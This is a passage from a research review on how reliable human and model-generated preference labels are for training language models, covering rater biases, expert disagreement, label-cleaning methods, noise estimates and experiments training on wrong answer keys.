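These experiments used models from 2023, and the raters were crowd workers with no special training in the subjects. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tone experiment on current models. Today's models make fewer factual mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, and training on raters' approval can make wrong answers more convincing to them.

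More recent studies of other tasks do find that people rely on surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to treat dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed some factual errors. Some reasoning errors are harder for people to spot than others. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas as more logical than slippery-slope arguments and appeals to the majority. Their judgments also depended on who had supposedly written the argument.

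The best of the newer evidence concerns summaries, which raters can check against the source. Most datasets in this field give each summary one human label, faithful or unfaithful, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

In the test, five language models judged each sentence separately in the summaries from four well-known datasets. A strict method gave each summary its lowest sentence score, and a lenient method gave it the average. For example, a summary with two good sentences and one bad one gets 0 under the strict method and 0.67 under the lenient one. The lenient score matched the human labels better for all five models on two of the datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

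When a language model wrongly flags a sentence, it distorts the strict score more than the average, so model errors could have produced the pattern. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had 492 sentences labelled by hand and calculated how inaccurate the models would have to be to produce the pattern through errors alone. All five were more accurate than that. A person also reviewed a sample of summaries that had been labelled "faithful" even though all five models had flagged the same sentence in them. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unsupported.

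Suspicious summaries of this kind made up 2% of those labelled faithful in one dataset and 40% in another. The datasets are older than the study, so it doesn't show how well raters judge the output of 2026 models. But the habit it describes is likely to matter more as answers get longer, because one false sentence among twenty barely affects a rater's overall impression.

### Whether experts do better

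Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained, well-motivated raters might reduce the biases they found. This is a reasonable hope, and developers already pay for such raters. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) recruited specialists in 30 college subjects and in mathematics at $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of how well models judge answers to questions about images.

These experts found errors that an answer key would have missed. Among worked solutions that had all reached the correct final answer, they rejected 40% for flaws in the reasoning. But in pilot rounds, three experts gave the same verdict on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. After Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, agreement rose to 75%. Part of that gain must come from telling people to ignore the doubtful cases, so it is not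 evidence that they caught more errors.

A study of how expertise affects labels would ideally have experts and crowd workers label the same answers. MultiPref, a public dataset, comes close to this. It has 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, and two crowd workers and two screened experts gave their preference on each one. Its creators assumed that raters within a group do not vary and left others to test this, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did.

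The assumption was wrong, since the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. The scale allowed ties, so this isn't quite the same as choosing at random. Still, about half the dataset has no expert verdict until somebody picks a rule for settling splits, and the rule greatly affects the results. Experts and crowd workers name opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons if every split counts as a tie, but on 29.8% if the rule favours whichever answer came first.

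Jha avoided the problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two pools, experts and crowd workers, picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these, or about 265. Their labels differed in 23.6% if we include cases where only one pool called a tie. Results were similar in MT-Bench, another dataset with two pools. Its creators and the experts they had recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

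Jha ranked the six models once by expert labels and once by crowd labels, and the order was the same because disagreements in both directions cancelled out in each model's average. This was partly luck, since two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the pool would alter a six-model ranking 28% of the time and a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

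### Why disagreement does not identify the better pool

The 9.2% measures disagreement between the crowd and the experts. Reading it as the crowd's error rate would assume that the experts were always right. Some disagreements may be matters of taste, as when an expert prefers a detailed answer and a layperson a shorter one. When they disagree over an answer that contains a false statement, one of them is wrong, but the labels do not show which.

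The disagreements between the crowd and the experts limit how much switching to expert labels could help. Suppose each of those 2,885 comparisons had one true winner. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would then change at most 9.2% of them from the wrong winner to the right one, and only if the experts were right every time the two pools picked opposite winners. If each pool were right in half of those cases, the switch would correct 4.6% of the labels and make another 4.6% wrong. Errors that both pools share would remain.

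A rater's expertise matters most if one treats the labels as evidence about a question that has an answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds this view of labels in Anthropic's early work on RLHF. The researchers on that project chose workers mostly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

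Some disagreement between raters comes from unclear instructions, so using better-qualified raters would not remove it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, compared a non-expert's labels with those of a professional annotation team. The labels matched only 41–44% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study attributes part of the gap to the instructions, which did not specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved".

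A direct test of expertise would train one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same answers, then count the factual errors each makes. Few, if any, studies have done this. MultiPref has the labels needed, but most datasets don't, often because their creators discarded the record of who gave which label. Jha expects the disagreement to carry over into reward models, but says this is a conjecture. It may carry over only in part. Random disagreements could cancel out in a reward model, as they did in the ranking, but a consistent preference for confident answers among crowd workers would not.

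*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters already, and that in such cases only the highest-quality labels can improve them. AI-written labels are also an imperfect substitute for expert ones. Jha tested three language models as judges, and for unknown reasons the judgments of all three agreed more with the crowd's than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

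### Experts on questions without an answer key

Expert labels are least reliable when there is nothing to check them against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

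The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall, agreement with researchers outside the pair fell from 53% to 49%. It rose to 68% only among the judgments that people described as strongly confident, which were 65 of the 353 remaining comparisons. The extra agreement therefore came from discussion combined with selection that excluded more than four-fifths of the data.

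To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would match the label 77% of the time. This figure describes agreement among experienced people on pairs chosen because one of them saw a clear difference. Each label is still one person's opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which was better.

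Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can catch such mistakes. But more careful raters would still disagree if they had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise (23% of disagreements), or weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently (21%).

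*InsightPro* (2026) reports something similar for research ideas in other fields. Three experts each scored 72 ideas on six qualities, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to correctness.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Physics calculations have right answers, but experts can get them wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first concluded that GPT-6 Astra had failed several of them. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

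Using those first verdicts as training labels would have penalized correct answers. The verdicts came from experts working on problems they had chosen in their own fields, so better-qualified raters would have been hard to find. A second look at the cases where the model and the expert disagreed exposed the mistakes.

Arithmetic shows why this happens more as models improve. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, the expert and the model err independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, they will disagree on 43% of questions, and the model will be right in only 7% of those disagreements. If the model is right 98% of the time, they will disagree on 6.9% of questions, and the model will be right in 71% of those disagreements. The expert is as accurate as before, but their disagreement is no longer good evidence that the model's answer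 is wrong.

A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine model answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. For the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and examinations, they found the model at fault in only four of 152 cases. In many of the other 148, grading software had failed to recognise a correct formula written in a different form, so these cases are weak evidence about human judgment. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because specialists in condensed matter theory wrote its questions. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions but had to repair 29 of those.

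For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. This kind of audit finds right answers marked wrong. But nobody rechecks questions where the model's answer matches the key, so the audit cannot find wrong answers marked right, a mistake Hosking's crowd workers often made.

### Time, pay and the use of AI by raters

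The experts in these studies had hours to work with, and some earned $250 an hour. Ordinary data work is very different. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour. Among those whose employer set an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation criteria.

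This is testimony from workers, gathered by organisations that campaign for them. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, and it did not measure how accurate the workers' labels were or how they affected a model. The testimony is consistent with what Hosking and colleagues observed, since checking facts is the slowest part of the job and the easiest to skip unnoticed.

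Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that employers had fired people for using AI, and one described it as a constant occurrence. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was their own termination letter. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using AI this way and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

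A fourth person, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. One person acting alone would have little effect. If one rater in 200 always picks the worse answer and does an equal share of the work, half a percent of the labels are reversed, but nobody knows how many others do the same.

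Raters who copy a chatbot's opinion could do more damage than the saboteur, although no one has measured this either. Most of them presumably use one of a few popular models, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like careful work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who review contractors' work are told not to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. These are clues to how someone wrote a comment, but they don't show whether the label is right.

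## How feedback is cleaned and what cleaning misses

Premise 3 is that curation removes wrong labels. Most cleaning methods compare a label with something easier to obtain than the truth, such as the same rater's other labels, other people's labels or a model's prediction. They therefore work well against careless mistakes, which stand out from the labels around them, but poorly against mistakes that many raters share.

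### Testing the raters

Developers screen candidate raters before hiring them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and then hide test comparisons with known answers among the ordinary work. If a rater must get at least 16 of 20 test comparisons right to stay, someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance.

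A test of 20 items removes nearly all the random clickers and few of the good raters, but it doesn't catch a false belief that no item covers. A rater who thinks people must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing relative can still get a perfect score. If the test's author shares that belief and writes an item about it, raters who know better will be marked wrong.

Another way to check raters, which needs no answer key, is to show them some items twice and record whether their labels match. In *Position*, a paper on whether raters' responses reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their first answer. They estimate that 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job.

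A developer can use the results to drop raters or give them less weight, for example by multiplying each rater's share of the training penalty by a consistency score. If the score is the raw rate at which raters match their own earlier labels, a rater who clicks at random between two answers would still get half weight, because they would match half the time. A rater who always picks the longer answer would get full weight, because their labels would always match.

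### How to spend 9,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can afford 9,000 judgments. They could buy one label on each of 9,000 pairs of answers, or three labels on each of 3,000 pairs, with the majority deciding. If each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the two plans compare as follows:

| | One label on 9,000 pairs | Three labels on 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the right final label | 7,200 (80%) | 2,688 (89.6%) |
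| Pairs with the wrong final label | 1,800 (20%) | 312 (10.4%) |
| Worth this many error-free labels | 3,240 | about 1,880 |

The last row uses the earlier result that, at a flip rate of 0.2, finding the better of two nearly equal answers takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would with no flipped labels. At a flip rate of 0.104, it takes about 1.6 times as many. By this measure, the plan with more wrong labels is better for training a reward model, because the model can average out mistakes across many similar pairs.

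Single labels win by this measure at any level of rater accuracy above one half. Let $d$ be the share of a rater's labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. For a majority of three, the same quantity is

$$\frac{d\,(3-d^2)}{2}$$

which is never more than 1.5 times $d$. The information in a label grows with the square of this quantity, so a majority label is worth at most 2.25 single labels, and it costs three.

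The calculation assumes that new pairs are free and resemble one another. Collecting three labels for each item is better if the only items available are 3,000 questions written by experts. It is also better for a test set, where each label has to be correct on its own because errors are not averaged out.

Questions of fact are harder because a reward model has few similar pairs to average over. Knowing whether one drug dose is correct helps little in judging the next. The result then depends on how many labels are right and how many are wrong. The single-label plan gives 4,512 more right labels than the three-label plan and 1,488 more wrong ones. Three labels are therefore better if a wrong label does more than about three times as much harm as a right label does good.

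The developer can get the same majority with fewer judgments by collecting two labels and asking for a third only if they differ, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Raters who are right 80% of the time differ on 32% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.32 judgments on average. The budget then covers about 3,880 pairs instead of 3,000, with the same 89.6% accuracy. None of these plans helps when most raters share a misconception, because a majority vote then makes the label less accurate.

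### Dropping disputed items

Some projects delete the pairs on which raters disagree. This raises the accuracy of the remaining labels, but partly by removing difficult questions.

In the earlier example, a dataset has 80 easy questions, on which each rater is right 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, on which a misconception lowers this to 40%. If a developer gets two labels on every question and keeps only the questions where the two agree, about 72 easy questions and 10 hard ones remain on average. Overall label accuracy rises from 84% to 91%. But almost half of the hard questions are gone, and label accuracy on the rest falls from 40% to 31%, because the misconception makes two raters more likely to both be wrong than to both be right.

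Deleting these questions would help somewhat, because most of their labels were wrong, but the developer would have no sign that most of the remaining labels on the hard questions were false.

### A committee of reward models

Software can check far more labels than people can. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used reward models to check Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected to make its early models helpful and harmless. They chose eight models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. For every pair of answers, they counted how many of the eight models scored the human rater's choice higher.

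All eight models agreed with the rater on 37.1% of pairs. Between four and seven agreed on 37.2%, between one and three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%. So on about a quarter of the pairs, fewer than half of the models agreed with the rater.

To find out why, three people re-examined 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement. Unlike the original raters, they could mark both answers as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. From these notes Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

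1. The rater made a clear mistake. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys.
2. The question is a matter of taste, such as where to go on holiday.
3. People use different criteria. For example, some prefer a direct answer and others a clarifying question.
4. People use the same criteria but differ on how serious a fault is.
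5. Both answers give harmful advice.
6. Both answers are false or irrelevant.

Only clear mistakes are wrong labels in the sense relevant to premise 3, because a difference in taste, criteria or threshold doesn't make any rater wrong. When both answers are bad, the rater may have to choose arbitrarily, and reversing the choice would be just as arbitrary. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" option so that developers can remove these pairs.

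Their cleaning method, source-aware cleaning, treats these problems differently. It flips every label that none of the eight models agree with, because clear mistakes were most common among those labels. It deletes the harmlessness comparisons on which only one to three models agree with the rater, since both answers were often bad. These deletions remove 31% of the harmlessness data. The method keeps everything else, including the matters of taste.

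The case for flipping labels rests on a small sample of 40 pairs that all eight models rejected. Where three new annotators overruled the original label, clear mistakes explained 64% of the cases. That percentage excludes pairs whose original label was not overruled, so it is not the chance that a flip is correct.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, and between 71% and 73% of the time with three other training methods. Because ties count in its favour, it would score above 50% even if the two models were equally good.

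A model trained on the cleaned data also predicted preferences better, with 83% accuracy compared with 72%. But each model seems to have been tested on its own version of the test set, and a cleaned test set has fewer disputed pairs to get wrong. None of these measures counts false statements, so a gain on them is not yet evidence of greater factual accuracy.

### Whether the method is circular

Using reward models to decide which human labels are wrong may spread mistakes that the models learned from human labels. If most raters favour long, confident answers, the models will too, and they will outvote a rater who correctly chose a short one.

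A committee of eight models protects against this only if its members make different mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The committee came from an earlier version of that ranking, but the concern applies to any group of models near the top of one leaderboard. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their eight models may not match true human preferences. Their three annotators sided with the original label more often when more of the models did, which partly answers the objection.

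Liu and colleagues, who work at the company Skywork AI, tested the objection more directly. They used reward models to keep some existing labels and flip others, and then asked people whether they agreed with the result:

| Models that did the filtering | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
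| Both older models together | 71% | 60% |
| Two models from the new procedure together | 86% | 92% |

If we take people's verdicts as correct, the two older models together would fix 60 labels and spoil 40 for every 100 they flipped. Adding the second model brought no improvement, as one would expect if the two shared most of their mistakes. The two new models would fix 92 and spoil 8. Circularity is therefore a real problem for ordinary reward models, but it can be avoided.

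### How Skywork used its human labels

The new models did better because of how Skywork produced them. The company gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of them contained prompts or answers written by AI. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, then spent about nine months checking a small part of the collection. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in all, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label.

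The annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but not leave the decision to them. Their labels formed a gold set, which guided eight rounds of the same procedure:

1. Train a reward model on labels written by language models, and test it on the gold set.
2. Find the pairs it gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each.
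3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in front of them.
4. Add the new labels to the training data and start again.

In a second stage, which needed no more human work, the researchers trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked labels. They used this model, the best model from the eight rounds, and language-model judges to sort the tens of millions of remaining pairs. They kept about 26 million pairs. Most of the other 14 million went unused, although one experimental model also trained on some of them with their labels reversed.

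Reward models trained on the 26 million pairs did much better than earlier ones. The best, with 8 billion parameters, averaged about 86% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. But in a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain.

Much of the improvement came from human labels. In one experiment, filtering by language models with no human examples raised a reward model's average score by only 0.1 points. In a longer, eight-round comparison, filtering without human guidance levelled off at 74–75%, while the full procedure reached 83%.

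The information and tools annotators had also mattered. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that had an average score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways. Pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI tools as well. The three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance, and checking without new information seems to help very little.

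This supports premise 3 better than any other result here, with some limits. Annotators prioritized pairs that a language model had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Some discarded pairs had no real difference between the answers, such as two clarifying questions worded slightly differently. Others may have been hard, and Liu and colleagues accept that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. The 92% is also a rate of agreement with people. If those people shared a false belief with the annotators who made the gold set, they would have approved the flips that spread it.

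### What a noise estimate measures

Published noise estimates make some datasets look almost half wrong. The estimates by Pan and colleagues come from Cleanlab, open-source software that flags a label when a model trained on other parts of the data confidently predicts a different one:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
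| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

"Noise" here means that a label was hard to predict from the others. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged labels as potentially noisy and report no human check of them. The 47.8% for SHP is the share of labels flagged this way, not the share that people got wrong. SHP takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and those votes may depend on who was reading as well as on what the comment said.

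The figure for HH-RLHF may have another cause. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in it, twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they treated each answer separately as good or bad. If so, the software could flag a poor answer that a rater had correctly preferred to an even worse one. The committee of eight reward models gives lower figures for the same dataset. All eight rejected 7% of its labels, and at least five rejected about 26%.

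A low estimate can also mislead. If every rater always chose the longer answer, a model could predict their labels perfectly, and the software would flag none of them. The 1.4% estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF shows that its labels are predictable, but that could be because they are accurate or because raters made the same mistakes.

The cleaning method in the same paper has this weakness too. It compares each label with the labels on answers with similar meanings, then removes the worst-fitting labels until it reaches the estimated share of noise. This worked well against errors the researchers had added. With 20% of the training labels flipped, it cut the average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. But suppose a dataset has ten versions of the missing-person question, and raters approved the 24-hour rule in nine of them. The correct label would then fit worst, so the method would tend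 to remove it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like clean data.

### Responses that may not be preferences

All of these methods assume that a rater had an opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions about which they had no settled view. They divide raters' responses into four kinds:

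- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no real preference, who answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and which may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled.

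They propose four tests to tell these apart. A rater should respond similarly when the same item is shown at different times, when a question is reworded, and when a pair of answers is shown in the opposite order. The rater's responses to different items about the same value should also be consistent.

Existing datasets allow only some of these tests. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, the researchers found 44 cases where someone had rated the same exchange from the same model more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They relied on their own judgment and had selected the cases for being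 inconsistent, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful it would be for a model to answer a request. Researchers used it to test whether rewording a request changes its rating. On three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is good evidence that some harm ratings depend heavily on wording, but three pairs are too few to estimate what share do.

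### Why a changed label may not be a corrected one

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared this with the variation in random groups of that rater's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped this verdict for 18.6% of requests.

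The details suggest that filtering has a smaller effect. The verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the simulation used all 150 PluriHarms requests, the 17 changes from filtering are about 11%, and the headline figure probably adds the two counts together. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other raters, so removing those other raters would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

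Even the smaller effect would matter to a developer, but it does not show that the new verdicts are better. The consistent raters were also stricter, so filtering by consistency left a stricter group. The measure of consistency may itself favour strictness. Requests within a theme differ in how dangerous they are, and a rater who gives a mild one 20 and a serious one 90 will show more variation than someone who gives both 95. The filter may therefore have removed some of the raters who judged each request most carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency does not prove validity, and that it is still unclear whether such filtering improves reward models.

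Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error on questions of fact than on judgments of harm. If someone says on Monday that a relative must wait 24 hours before calling the police and on Thursday that there is no such rule, at least one answer was wrong. Someone who changes their mind about whether a request is harmful may only have thought of another consideration. A developer can also correct a label on the 24-hour rule by checking police advice, but there is no similar reference for how much harm is too much. Whoever sets up the filter has to decide whose standard of harm to use, and a different choice would flip different labels.

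## What cleaner labels do to error rates

Premise 4 is that fewer wrong labels lead to fewer model errors. Researchers have tested this in many experiments by training the same model on cleaner and dirtier versions of the same labels and comparing the results. Some of their conclusions contradict each other, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### Four ways to measure an improvement

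| Measure | What researchers count | How it can improve without fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | Comparisons in which the reward model picks the labelled winner | The reward model gets better at judging style |
| Win rate | Comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer | The answers become more appealing |
| Benchmark accuracy | Correct answers to questions with an answer key | The model recalls the test questions, or formats its answers better |
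| Checked factual errors | Statements that someone has verified as false | The model says less |

A reward model's accuracy is an average over many kinds of comparison, so cleaning the labels can raise it while making the model worse at judging facts. Suppose a test has 80 comparisons that depend on style and 20 that depend on facts. Before cleaning, a reward model gets 56 of the style comparisons and 14 of the factual ones right, for an accuracy of 70%. After cleaning, it gets 72 and 10 right, for an accuracy of 82%, but its accuracy on facts has fallen from 70% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

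A more accurate judge may also fail to train a better model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a program called xVerify was far better than the standard checker at recognising correct mathematical answers, but using it to supply rewards raised the trained model's accuracy by only 0.8 points. In another, a judge that worked through a checklist did worse than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better models.

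Win rates share the weaknesses of the raters or models that judge the outputs. In the InstructGPT study, for example, raters preferred the RLHF model even though it invented content at more than twice the rate of the version trained only by imitation.

Accuracy on a maths test is much closer to an error rate than a win rate is, because when a model answers every question, any answer that isn't right is an error. But it is weak evidence of how often the model invents a citation or a drug dose in conversation. Measuring that would require someone to check the model's statements one by one, which is slow and expensive. The best-known experiments on label noise use maths problems or win rates instead.

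### Training on a wrong answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model with 7 billion parameters. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and software gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

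$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. A label here is an entry in the answer key. If the key lists 40 and the right answer is 42, training pushes the model towards 40.

The wrong labels were mistakes that the same model had made. They came from a dataset that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *Spurious Rewards*, an earlier paper that reported large gains from training on wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in another form.

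To remove the correct labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and then had software and GPT-5 compare the supposedly wrong labels with that list. They refined the instructions until a check of 100 cases by hand found no mistakes. In all they removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with a wrong answer attached. (If 16.4% is the true share of correct labels, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about one time in a hundred, so a few may have survived.)

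Training on these wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy fell by 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American school competitions. An appendix gives slightly different losses of 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points. The AIME and AMC sets are small. The AIME test covered two years of 30 problems each, so ten points is about six problems. The similar losses across all three tests are stronger evidence than the loss on any one of them.

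The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one that Zhu and Kang rewarded simply for putting any final answer in a box, so it seems to have learned nothing useful from the labels beyond the format. It received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones because it already tended to give those wrong answers. It also explored less than the model trained on correct labels. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for that model, and when it could make several attempts at a problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

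Random labels did even more damage. When the answer key contained arbitrary whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A label that matches none of the 16 attempts has no effect, because every attempt gets the same reward. The damage may come from rare accidental matches, because GRPO pushes the model hard towards each one. If one attempt in 16 matches, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each successful attempt when half of them match.

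Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. The average loss was 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and rose steadily to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

They then tried five algorithms that should cope better with noise or make training more stable. With half the labels wrong, none beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. One of the five corrects the rewards using an estimate of the noise rate, and it failed even though the researchers gave it the true rate. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why standard corrections fit this kind of training poorly. Many estimate how often one category gets mistaken for another, such as a cat for a dog, but wrong answers to a maths problem don't fall into a fixed list of categories.

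### Six hundred database questions

The wrong maths labels were artificial, so Zhu and Kang ran a second experiment on mistakes people had made. They used BIRD, a public dataset that pairs English questions with database queries meant to answer them. In training, software runs both the model's query and the dataset's query, and rewards the model if the results match.

The researchers randomly selected 600 questions. One researcher proposed a correction wherever the answer key was wrong, a second checked it, and another stepped in if they disagreed. They corrected 372 of the 600 answers, or 62%. They then trained five open models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the questions with the original key and again with the corrected one. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained with the original key than with the corrected one. The test questions had a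 separate answer key, in which others had already corrected 161 of 498 entries.

This strongly supports premise 4, because the errors were natural, the models were fairly large and the effect appeared in all five. However, many questions in BIRD are ambiguous, and Zhu and Kang had themselves reviewed the corrections to the test, so some of the gain may come from reading those questions the same way in training and testing.

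In a smaller example of natural errors from Gupta and Joshi's survey, an audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a maths checker were correct, often written in an unexpected notation or language. Repairing such mistakes during training raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The gain came from rewarding correct answers that the checker had missed, whereas a wrong answer key also rewards wrong answers.

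### Two studies that found noise almost harmless

Shao and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same source of maths problems, but replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps of training it had gained:

- 29.1 points with the correct answer key
- 27.1 points when the key was the model's own most common answer
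- 24.1 points when the key contained only wrong answers (or so they thought)
- 21.4 points when each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it said
- 13.8 points when any answer in a box earned a reward

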